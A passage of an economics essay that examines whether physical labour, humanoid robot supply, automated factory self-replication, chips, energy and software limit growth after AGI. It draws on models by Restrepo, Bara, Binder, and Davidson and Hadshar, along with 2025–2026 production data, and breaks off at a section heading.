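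Restrepo's definition is broader than the usual meaning of "bottleneck". In a Cobb–Douglas function, output can grow without limit even if physical work stays fixed. Physical work still counts as a bottleneck under his definition because its value keeps rising as thinking grows. If thinking and physical work have equal weights, a hundred times as much thinking makes an extra hour of physical work worth ten times as much.

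In the model, people and computers can both do any task:

work done = human labour + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour, and it differs from task to task. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge that makes α finite for every task, and assumes that compute grows without limit. If only people did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, so its value would rise until using compute for it became profitable, however large α was. Computers therefore end up doing at least part of every bottleneck task, and output grows at the same rate as compute. Wages stop keeping up with output, because no employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job. Restrepo finds that average wages stay above their pre-AGI level, but labour's share of income shrinks towards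 zero.

Restrepo assumes in this model that computers can control whatever machines a task needs, and where necessary treats "compute" as a bundle of computing and energy. The model does not include robot factories, delivery times or how long robots last. That may be reasonable for the very long run, but it leaves open how long the robots would take to become available.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could already do mathematics and logic, which people find hard, but struggled to see, walk and handle objects, which people do easily. This is called Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) builds the paradox into the model by giving physical tasks a much larger α than mental ones. Bara cites estimates of 10^11 to 10^13 operations a second for a language model's reasoning and 10^15 to 10^18 for skilled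 handling or navigation.

For at least one essential physical task, Bara makes α infinite, so that no amount of compute can replace people. If physical work has weight β in a Cobb–Douglas function, workers then keep a share β of income permanently, and

growth of output = (1 − β) × growth of compute + β × (growth of labour + growth of labour's productivity)

The next table compares the long-run results when compute doubles every year and human labour stays fixed. The last two rows give mental and physical work equal weights. The last row also lowers the elasticity from Bara's value of 1 to one half.

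| Physical work | Output | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and machines can do all of it | Doubles every year | Level off | Falls to zero |
| Only people can do it, elasticity 1 | Grows 41% a year | Grow 41% a year | 50% |
| Only people can do it, elasticity 0.5 | Levels off | Level off | Rises to 100% |

In the last row, if the two kinds of work start in equal amounts, output can at most double, while wages rise up to fourfold. Physical tasks that are hard to automate therefore protect workers' income but slow growth. If the elasticity is below 1, growth eventually stops unless physical work becomes more productive.

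Bara assumes an infinite α without showing that any real task has one. The human body does all these tasks on very little energy, which is evidence against the assumption. If α is large but finite, physical work is still automated, but late. In Bara's numerical example this takes 92 years, but the example mistakenly gives the world 10^22 operations a year. The estimate it uses is 10^22 a second, about 30 million times as much. Correcting the units cuts the wait to about six years if compute grows by 22% a year, as the example assumes, and to just over one year if it grows 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured in 2026. But the example has only 500,000 full-time workers. Replacing the physical work of 2 billion people at the same α would take about ten years of 2.6-fold annual growth in compute.

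Even then, the compute would be useless without machines to control. A more complete formula would be

physical work = human labour + the smaller of (what the robots can do, what the compute can control)

Neither paper includes the part of this limit that comes from robots. Replacing 2 billion people would take 2 billion robots if each did as much work as one person, or about 700 million if each worked three shifts a day at human speed.

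### How many humanoid robots factories make

Humanoid robots could, in principle, do many different jobs in places built for people. Nearly all of them are made in China, and the most quoted production figures come from its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that Gan Xiaobin, a deputy department head at the ministry, forecast on 7 July that output would exceed 100,000 in 2026. C114通信网's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026) reports that a vice-minister, Ke Jixin, repeated the forecast in mid-July and put output at about 20,000 in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. 高's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that another official, Wei Wei, gave the same half-year figure and forecast on 19 October. All three officials work for the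 same ministry, so their statements don't independently confirm one another. To meet the forecast, factories would have to make about 60,000 robots in the second half of the year, about 50% more than in the first.

An industry group counted more than 40,000 Chinese shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, or 97% of the world total. But 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, warns against comparing that figure with the 14,400 shipments in an earlier report for 2025, because neither report included its counting method.

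Independent counts of humanoid robots for 2025 are roughly similar in scale. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts world production at just over 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The research firm Omdia counted 13,317 deliveries, according to All About Industries. Part of the gap exists because one figure measures production and the other deliveries. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, while Omdia's count for the company is 4,200.

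Forecasts have varied even more. In January, *2026人形机器人产业展望* (任, 郑 and 周, 2026) collected predictions for China's 2026 total that ranged from 62,500 to 200,000. Given the first-half figures, 62,500 looks too low.

Tesla has fallen far short of its plans. Elon Musk told employees in March 2025 that the company hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, reports that trial production was still below 1,000 by the third quarter. Tesla has also announced plans for a production line that could make a million a year. The Chinese carmaker XPeng aims to make more than 1,000 humanoids a month by the end of 2026, according to Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026*.

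### Who buys them, and how long they last

Few of these robots do ordinary work. Interact Analysis estimates that about 10% of those made in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment. The real-world projects were mostly small trials, which depended heavily on government subsidies, strategic investments and partnerships with suppliers.

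Unitree's sales show the same pattern. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from research and education, 17.4% from commercial uses such as displays, and 9% from industry. According to a company filing quoted by the website Live in the Future, tour guides and similar roles made up roughly 50% to 70% of the industry revenue. If both figures are right, manufacturing and inspection brought in less than 5% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. Both figures come second-hand from company documents, but they fit Interact Analysis' broader estimate.

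There is little public evidence about how long a humanoid robot lasts in a factory. Interact Analysis calls hardware endurance inadequate but gives no lifetime. One of the better records comes from Figure, an American robot maker. In November 2025 it reported that its robots at a BMW plant had logged more than 1,250 hours over eleven months, and that the forearm failed most often. A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year. Figure has since retired the model for a newer one, so the 1,250 hours don't show how long the robots could have lasted.

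The cost of robot work depends heavily on how long the robots last. 中国电子报 puts the 2025 world market for humanoids at 2.88 billion yuan for about 17,000 robots, or roughly $24,000 each. Before electricity, repairs and supervision, a robot at that price would cost $19 an hour if it lasted 1,250 hours and $1 an hour if it lasted 24,000 hours (twelve years of full-time work).

### The robots already in factories

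Industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that weld, paint or move parts, are far more common than humanoids. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), Chinese manufacturers have about 2 million in operation, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, which has the second-largest stock. China also accounts for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide each year. A year's output of 100,000 humanoids would equal only 5% of China's stock of industrial robots.

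Companies worldwide installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, hardly more than in 2021. Part of the reason is the cost of setting them up. Engineers usually have to design the workstation, make special grippers and program the arm for each job, which may not be worthwhile for a factory that makes small batches of many products. Software that let an arm learn new jobs quickly could raise demand a good deal and get more work out of the arms already installed. However, arms fixed to the floor still couldn't do jobs that require moving around, such as stocking shelves or repairing roofs.

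Chinese production is growing faster. Beijing Youth Daily's *我国人形机器人整机产品超全球半数* (2026) reports that China's output of industrial robots rose 28% in the first half of 2026, while its output of service robots rose 11.9%. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that China became a net exporter of industrial robots for the first time in 2025.

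### The parts that could run short

A humanoid's body usually has 20 to 40 actuators, the units that move its joints. An electric motor turns fast but with little force, so each actuator needs gears to trade speed for force. Many joints use strain-wave gears, in which a thin steel cup bends against a toothed ring. Others use planetary roller screws, which surround a threaded shaft with smaller threaded rollers and convert the motor's rotation into a straight push. Manufacturers must grind both parts very precisely, and it takes time to get enough grinding machines and people who can run them.

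The cost shares in this table are rough, because few robot makers publish theirs and designs differ.

| Part | Share of parts cost | Main producers |
|---|---|---|
| Body actuators, with gears and screws | About half | China; Japan for precision gears; Germany and Switzerland for roller screws |
| Hands | 15–20% | China and the United States, often the robot makers themselves |
| Rare-earth magnets | 1–2% | China, with about nine tenths of world output |
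| Computer, with memory chips | About 10% | US designs made in Taiwan; memory from South Korea and the United States |

Rare-earth magnets are the cheapest item in the table, but they can still be a serious bottleneck because compact motors need them, and other magnets would make the motors heavier or weaker. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and Musk said this was affecting Optimus. American manufacturers could therefore run short of magnets for political reasons even when China has plenty.

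Dexterous hands are difficult to build because they need many small motors or tendons, as well as touch sensors, in a space that takes constant knocks. Musk has described the hand and forearm as most of the engineering difficulty of Optimus, which fits with Figure's forearm failures.

Chinese robot makers can get most of the parts they need at home. *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台* (刘, 2026) lists precision gears, motor systems, batteries, sensors and AI chips among the parts with Chinese suppliers, and notes that the electric car industry already has experience with many of them. Zhang Feng, who heads the industry group behind the 40,000 count, goes further and says that Chinese firms now make everything from key chips to complete robots. He has an interest in saying so, and his claim doesn't show whether those parts match the best foreign ones or how quickly suppliers could make more.

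Designers can also avoid some scarce parts. 任 and colleagues describe a small humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot whose roughly egg-sized joints use quasi-direct drive, which combines a strong motor with simple gears. The joints don't need strain-wave gears or roller screws, but a motor strong enough to work with less gearing tends to be larger and to need more magnet material.

Memory is harder to remove from a robot's design. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes. 100,000 robots with that much each would need as much memory as about 44,000 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators. The two use different types of memory, but robots would still compete with data centres for space in memory factories, which is already short.

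### From 100,000 a year to 100 million

Raising output from 100,000 robots a year to 100 million means multiplying it by a thousand. The time this takes is

years = log(1,000) / log(yearly growth factor)

| Yearly growth factor | Years needed | Where growth has been about this fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 28 | China's industrial robot output, first half of 2026 |
| 1.5 | 17 | China's electric and plug-in hybrid car sales, 2015–2024 |
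| 2 | 10 | None, a round number |
| 5 | 4.3 | China's humanoid output in 2026, if the forecast holds |

The fivefold growth rate starts from a very small base. An industry that makes 20,000 robots can grow by buying spare capacity from companies that make motors, batteries and car parts, but once it makes 10 million, it has to wait for its suppliers to build new plants.

Building 100 million robots a year would take 3 billion actuators, at 30 per robot. If each robot also contains 3 kilograms of rare-earth magnets, it would take 300,000 tonnes of magnets a year, roughly as much as the world now makes for all uses. Building 100,000 robots a year would take only 300 tonnes, so magnets could be plentiful for several more years of rapid growth and then suddenly run short. Opening a mine and the plants to process its ore can take longer than building a robot factory.

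At today's average price, 100 million robots a year would cost $2.4 trillion, or about 2% of world output. Investors could fund this if the robots did enough useful work, and mass production should lower the price. The growth of electric car production is probably a better guide to how fast robot production could grow than a single year of humanoid production, though electric cars had to displace a product that already worked well. A robot that could do most physical jobs might attract investment much faster, and robots might help to build more robots.

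If robot output doubled every year until it reached 100 million a year, there would be about 200 million robots by then, far short of 2 billion, even if none had worn out. If production then stayed at 100 million a year, the number of working robots would level off at 300 million if each lasted three years, or 1.2 billion if each lasted twelve.

### Is control software the real limit?

A robot is useful only if something can control it, and many people in the industry think control is a harder problem than supply. Interact Analysis describes three goals that robot makers can't yet meet all at once: working without human help, handling several kinds of task, and being fast and reliable enough to pay for themselves. It says the causes include immature AI and a severe shortage of data on physical tasks. Language models could learn from existing text, but there is no comparable collection of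 recordings of what a hand feels and does as it picks up a cup.

Sales in 2025 support this view. By the end of the year, UBTECH, another Chinese manufacturer, could build more than 6,000 robots a year, but it sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025. Some of that capacity opened late, so the gap between the two figures isn't an exact measure of unused capacity. Even so, a company seriously short of factory space would probably have sold a larger share of what it could make.

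Unitree's plans for the money from its stock-market listing also suggest that software is the priority. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) reports that the company set aside 2.022 billion yuan for robot AI models, 1.11 billion for improving the robot's body and only 624 million for a manufacturing base. However, a robot assembly plant is cheap compared with a chip factory, so a small budget can still buy a large increase in output. The spending on the robot's body suggests that Unitree doesn't consider the hardware finished.

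Hardware and software are also hard to separate. Better control software can make up for a cheap, imprecise arm, but it can't make a worn gear last longer or give a hand a sense of touch that its sensors don't provide. Building more robots also helps improve the software, because developers use them to collect data. 高 reports that China is testing or using such machines in more than 300 kinds of setting, including warehouses, shops and homes. Simulation and video of people at work may reduce the number of robots developers need for training, although skills learned that way don't always carry over to real objects.

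For now, software and reliability look like tighter limits than factory capacity. That could change quickly, because a software update can reach every compatible robot in days. Suppose humanoid output doubles every year from 100,000 in 2026, and control software becomes good enough for most physical jobs at the end of 2030. The world would then have about 3 million humanoids. If each replaced one worker, they could do the work of 0.15% of 2 billion people. From then on, the number of robots would be the limit. Weak demand before 2030 would make the shortage worse, since manufacturers have little reason to build factories for robots that customers can't yet use.

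Interact Analysis expects a slower change, with large-scale commercial use beginning only after 2032. It forecasts that shipments for real-world work will grow from about 2,000 in 2025 to more than 700,000 a year by 2035, or roughly 80% a year for a decade. The forecast depends on how fast robot control improves, so a sudden advance in AI could make it far too low.

Someone may also have to check the robots' work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the bottleneck is human verification, the effort people spend confirming that automated work is right and taking responsibility for it. Misplaced boxes in a warehouse are easy to count, but a bad repair inside a wall may stay hidden for years. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, adding robots saves little labour.

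AI can also raise physical output without new robots, by helping the people who already do the work. It can give a technician instructions for repairing an unfamiliar machine, or plan a driver's routes to avoid empty journeys. In Bara's growth formula, this appears as higher labour productivity. The gains may be large where mistakes and poor coordination waste much of the working day, but a bricklayer who already works efficiently can't lay many more bricks in an hour.

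## How fast could automated factories reproduce themselves?

Robots would be scarce for a much shorter time if they could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power plants needed to make them. At present people do part of the work at every step, so a new factory is worth building only if there are workers to run it. If machines could do all the work, their number could grow exponentially, because each new machine could help build more.

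### Growth without a fixed workforce

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what growth models imply in that case. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, because there are no extra people to work with it. Eventually all the savings go on replacing worn-out equipment, and only better technology keeps output growing. Once machines can fully replace workers, an extra machine adds as much as the last one did, and the machine stock follows

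change in K = sAK − dK

K is the number of machines, A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is again the yearly rate of wear. K therefore grows at a yearly rate of sA − d, which doesn't depend on the size of the workforce or on new inventions. If inventions also raise A, growth accelerates. For example, the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

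Making consumer goods could still require people. If machines and people are complements in that work, the number of machines can grow explosively while consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive. With a Cobb–Douglas production function that gives capital a weight of one third, consumption grows a third as fast as the machine stock.

Some of the work of making machines might also be hard to automate. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, machines could do the other 19, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. This assumes that displaced workers, such as accountants, can learn the remaining task.

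### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum speed of such an economy. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in making more of itself. For an economy with a single product,

growth = (1 − share of output used up as inputs) / (capital per unit of yearly output) − depreciation

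Suppose it takes two units of capital to produce one unit of output a year, production uses up 20% of output as inputs, and 10% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then

0.8/2 − 0.1 = 0.3

or 30% a year. If new machines start building others immediately, the economy doubles in 2.3 years. Running the same machines for twice as many hours halves the capital needed per unit of output, so growth rises to 0.8/1 − 0.1, or 70%, and doubling takes about one year. This assumes that machines wear out with age. If they wore out twice as fast when they worked twice as long, growth would be 60%.

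A real economy makes many products, and each of them must satisfy

output = inputs used up + replacements for worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

The Von Neumann rate is the highest growth rate at which some mix of industries can make enough of every product to sustain that growth. (Mathematically, the rate is an eigenvalue and the mix is its eigenvector.) An industry that needs a lot of capital doesn't have to grow more slowly than the others, because the economy can devote more of its output to expanding it, though this slows everything else a little.

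### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder calculates the rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays. He uses the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. He adds official data on public infrastructure, such as roads and water systems, and on each industry's equipment and buildings, including how fast they lose value. He assumes that AI and robots replace all workers but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

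The result depends on how intensively the existing plants run. "Full production" means no machine is idle during the shifts a plant already works. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, stopping only for maintenance. In the last column, plants never stop. Each row adds one cost or delay to the row above.

| Growth rate per year | Current operation | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
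|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and compute have to be built | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital arrives with a delay | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.61 means the economy is 84% larger after a year. With free labour, the doubling times from left to right are 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 years. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. It would then double every nine to fourteen months, before any consumption.

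Having to build robots and compute slows growth surprisingly little. In the central case, a robot costs $30,000 and works almost without a break, so it does the work of about four full-time people. If their labour costs $30 an hour, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI accelerators costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times as much compute, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, a doubling time of a year and a half.

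Both central estimates are optimistic compared with the evidence on today's robots. Six weeks of continuous work is about 1,000 hours, so a robot that lasted only the 1,250 hours logged in Figure's BMW trial would barely produce enough to replace itself. For compute, Binder assumes that 10^15 operations a second match a human brain, while the estimates Bara cites for skilled handling go up to 10^18, a thousand times more. The tenfold test covers only a small part of that range.

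In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. Making robots would account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%.

Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries to check whether the United States is a special case, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. The rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data look unreliable. The American rate on these tables is 0.54. China is missing because Binder couldn't find reliable data. This is an important gap because so much of the world's robot production is there.

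The calculation also leaves out trade, so American industries have to make every input themselves, including those the country now imports. It measures physical output rather than GDP, since prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful. It also assumes that AI can already do all the work at the start. Grilo (2026), commenting on a podcast interview with Binder in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, thinks the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

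### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too few machine tools, to grow at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates a planner who redirects investment as fast as possible without letting anyone's consumption fall. In the simulation, machinery and metal production double within months because they start so small. Energy production takes longer to double because power plants need a lot of capital and the energy industry is already large.

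| Time until energy output reaches | Current operation | Emergency operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

The table assumes that new capital works immediately. With a half-year delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even with emergency operation, and the second takes another 2.3 years. The popular summary, "the economy could double every year", therefore applies only after several years of rebuilding.

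The transition doesn't need everyone to invest. Binder also considers a separate automated sector in which outside investors put a fixed share of GDP each year. If they invest 13% of GDP, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Because growth compounds, a small start delays the boom by less than one might expect, provided that the new sector can make everything it needs.

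### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, starts earlier, while people still do the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots take over the factories, and eventually very small machines build things at the scale of atoms (nanotechnology).

In the first stage, AI might watch workers through phone cameras, give them advice in real time and coordinate whole projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10.

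A tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with the limits of existing equipment. Binder's utilisation figures imply that running American plants every hour of the week would only roughly double their output. Any further increase would need better methods or more plants. The tripling from better organisation also looks high. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder reports that a plant in the top tenth of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data.

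Once robots can do all the physical work, Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling of the robot population at about a year. The world's last doubling took six. They reach the estimate in two ways:

- American manufacturing produced value in 2022 equal to about 48% of its physical capital, which suggests doubling in roughly two years. Better direction by AI might make this two to four times faster.
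- A $100,000 robot that works day and night, as well as the best workers, could earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, raise this to one or two years. Cheaper planning and design by AI might then halve it.

They call the note rough and put more weight on the manufacturing data. The note's agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the method to them, and Davidson later commented on Binder's drafts.

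### Would growth keep accelerating?

If technology doesn't improve, the growth rate levels off. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to keep rising because industries tend to cut costs as they gain experience. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones, and the growth rate doubles. Across the US economy, production has had to double about three times to halve costs. Many individual industries have needed between one and ten doublings. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

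Suppose the time it takes the robot population to double halves after every three doublings. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The population then grows 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take if every doubling took a year.

Past progress may be a poor guide here, because much of the cost-cutting came from saving labour. Binder finds that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy more than halved between 1947 and 2017. Manufacturers cut costs by replacing workers with machinery, but this raised the amount of capital used per unit of output. Once labour is almost free, saving more of it would do little to help factories reproduce faster.

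But inventors try to save on whatever is expensive, which in an automated economy would be capital. Factories could also go back to older methods, or do without offices and car parks. Binder combines several such changes and estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The estimate is uncertain. For one change, a switch to cheaper and shorter-lived equipment, the AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far each type of equipment could be changed, without measurements to support them.

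Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for how fast automated factories could ultimately reproduce. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but rats find their food ready-made, while factories would need steel, electricity and computer chips to be produced first.

### Can leading-edge chips double every year?

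Chips may be the hardest product to double. On Binder's figures, each accelerator replaces about 16 workers, so the 15 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 could replace about 240 million people. If replacing a worker takes ten times as much compute, they could replace 24 million, and if it takes a thousand times as much, the top of Bara's range, only 240,000. The compute needed to do a person's job therefore determines whether chips would be plentiful at the start or too scarce to control most robots.

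Later on, chip production has to keep pace with the rest of the economy. ASML's plans imply that the world's capacity to print leading-edge chips will grow by about 27% a year, doubling in about three years. Those plans reflect ordinary investors and human workers, so an automated economy could presumably expand faster, but doubling every year would require a growth rate nearly four times as high.

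Binder doubts that chips would hold growth back, because they make up a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs. An industry with long lead times can start building early. If plants take two years to build and the economy doubles every year, chipmakers need three times their existing capacity under construction. The unfinished plants would add only 6% to the economy's capital if existing ones made up 2% of it.

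This works once the economy has the right mix, but it is less convincing for the first few doublings, when today's chip industry would need far more lithography machines than anyone can make. Binder has acknowledged that his data could hide this problem, because they give capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broad industries, so a leading-edge chip plant gets the same figure as much simpler electronics factories. His later work includes separate delays for chip plants and still finds a rate of 0.68 with emergency operation, but it assumes that AI removes all permit delays and shortens the physical steps to the fastest times yet demonstrated. Robots could also use older types of chip, which don't need EUV lithography, for jobs that take less computing.

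### Construction time

A plant under construction uses up resources but produces nothing. If r is the growth rate without delays and T is the average delay in years, Binder shows that in a simple economy the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gT)

| Rate without delays | Half-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Growth continues even with two-year delays, but the delays sharply reduce the benefit of better machines. In the last column, doubling the undelayed rate raises actual growth by only about 45%. The kind of acceleration Davidson and Hadshar expect would therefore also need much faster construction.

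Binder's main table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the building time, because materials arrive throughout construction. A six-month delay therefore means the plant takes a year to build, which is towards the fast end for factories today. With delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46.

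### Raw materials and energy

Metals would get more expensive, but this probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings. Binder estimates that in an economy ten times the present size, miners would need 3.3 times as much capital per tonne of copper and 1.4 times as much per tonne of iron. Mining is a small part of the economy, so higher metal prices would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. After that, copper could become far more expensive because most of the remaining copper is in ordinary rock, though aluminium can replace it in most wiring.

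Resources limit growth more in the very long run. Trammell and Korinek give land and natural resources a fixed weight of 5% in a Cobb–Douglas production function. With a fixed supply of land, building more machines eventually brings diminishing returns, and growth then needs new technology. But output per machine would fall slowly, by about 29% after ten doublings of the machine stock.

Energy is a more immediate problem. Binder finds that there is too little oil to build an economy five times the present size with today's methods, and that burning enough coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. An economy powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year with emergency operation, even at the prices expected for 2030. Binder has accepted that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply. A nuclear-powered economy would grow at 0.50 a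 year.

These figures are well below the 0.70 in the main table, which comes from simply doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels. With solar power and the same construction delays, growth would be about 0.4 and doubling would take roughly a year and three quarters. Binder puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

Solar growth is slow because of energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a panel takes a year to produce that much energy, a solar-powered economy can't grow faster than 100% a year, compounded continuously, even if nothing else requires energy. *Energy and Growth* (Lemoine, 2025) models a related danger for oil and gas. If each deposit yields too little energy, the economy can't reinvest enough to tap the next one and never reaches steady growth.

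In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a very light solar power system that would last one year instead of 25 and generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including the energy and time needed to build its factories, the system could double about every two weeks. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. It shows that energy need not be the limit, but not how fast robots and chips could be produced, because they have longer supply chains that Binder found harder to analyse from basic physics.

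### Consumption and regulation

Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if its owners reinvested half of its output. Consumption would double at the same rate, so people could get rich quickly without reinvesting everything.

Binder argues that competition would keep investment high, in response to doubts about who would buy so much. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one did so while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the production after two years. This gives military rivals a strong incentive to reinvest. The incentive is weaker for countries that trust each other, and we can't infer from it what shareholders or voters would choose.

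Binder similarly argues that a country that banned automated factories would fall behind its neighbours, so at least one government would allow them. Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* describes roughly annual doubling as the result even under heavy regulation. The input-output tables can't establish this, because they include what American firms spent complying with 2017 regulations but not the effect of a ban or a permit that takes five years.

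The argument from competition is also weakest for leading-edge chips, the hardest product to make. A permissive country could build its own steelworks and robot plants, but it would still need these chips, which are made with ASML's machines. A few governments acting together could restrict the supply of those machines for years, though probably not forever.

### Average plants and new plants

Binder's tables describe the average existing plant, but growth depends on the cost of the next one, which can be quite different. The official data count equipment at its depreciated value, so a machine halfway through its life may count for half its original price while still doing nearly as much work as when it was new. A new plant with the same output would then cost more than the tables suggest. In the one-sector example, raising capital per unit of output from 2 to 3 cuts growth from 30% to about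 17%.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Some measured depreciation is obsolescence, which wouldn't occur if technology stood still. New plants could also copy the best existing ones rather than the average, and builders who put up the same factory hundreds of times would learn to do it more cheaply. We can't tell from today's data which errors are larger, because no country has expanded all its heavy industry nearly this fast. The cost of the first few highly automated factories, including the machine tools and power plants that supply them, would be better evidence.

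## Can better software make up for a fixed stock of chips?

Even on optimistic estimates, automated factories take months to double their output, while a company can start running a better algorithm on all its chips within days. Some researchers therefore think the fastest AI progress will come from a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing new chips.

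### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine an AI that can do every task in AI research and assume the stock of chips stays fixed from the day it arrives. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the same chips could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and probably millions within a few years.

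*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar number. If AI matched top researchers and needed no more computing to run than today's models, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of them, while the leading companies employ only thousands. But the first such AI may need much more computing. Eth and Davidson accept that it might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thinking, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

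Whether progress then speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months each doubling takes | Result |
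|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Progress is steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Progress accelerates |

In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after eight months. That can't happen, because a fixed set of chips must have some limit to what it can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think the limit lies just above human ability.

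The general condition uses the returns to research, R, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/R − 1)

times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if R is above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With R = 3, the next four take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. With R = 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in ten months in that case, so even a loop that fizzles out could bring a year of fast progress.

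### Are the returns above 1?

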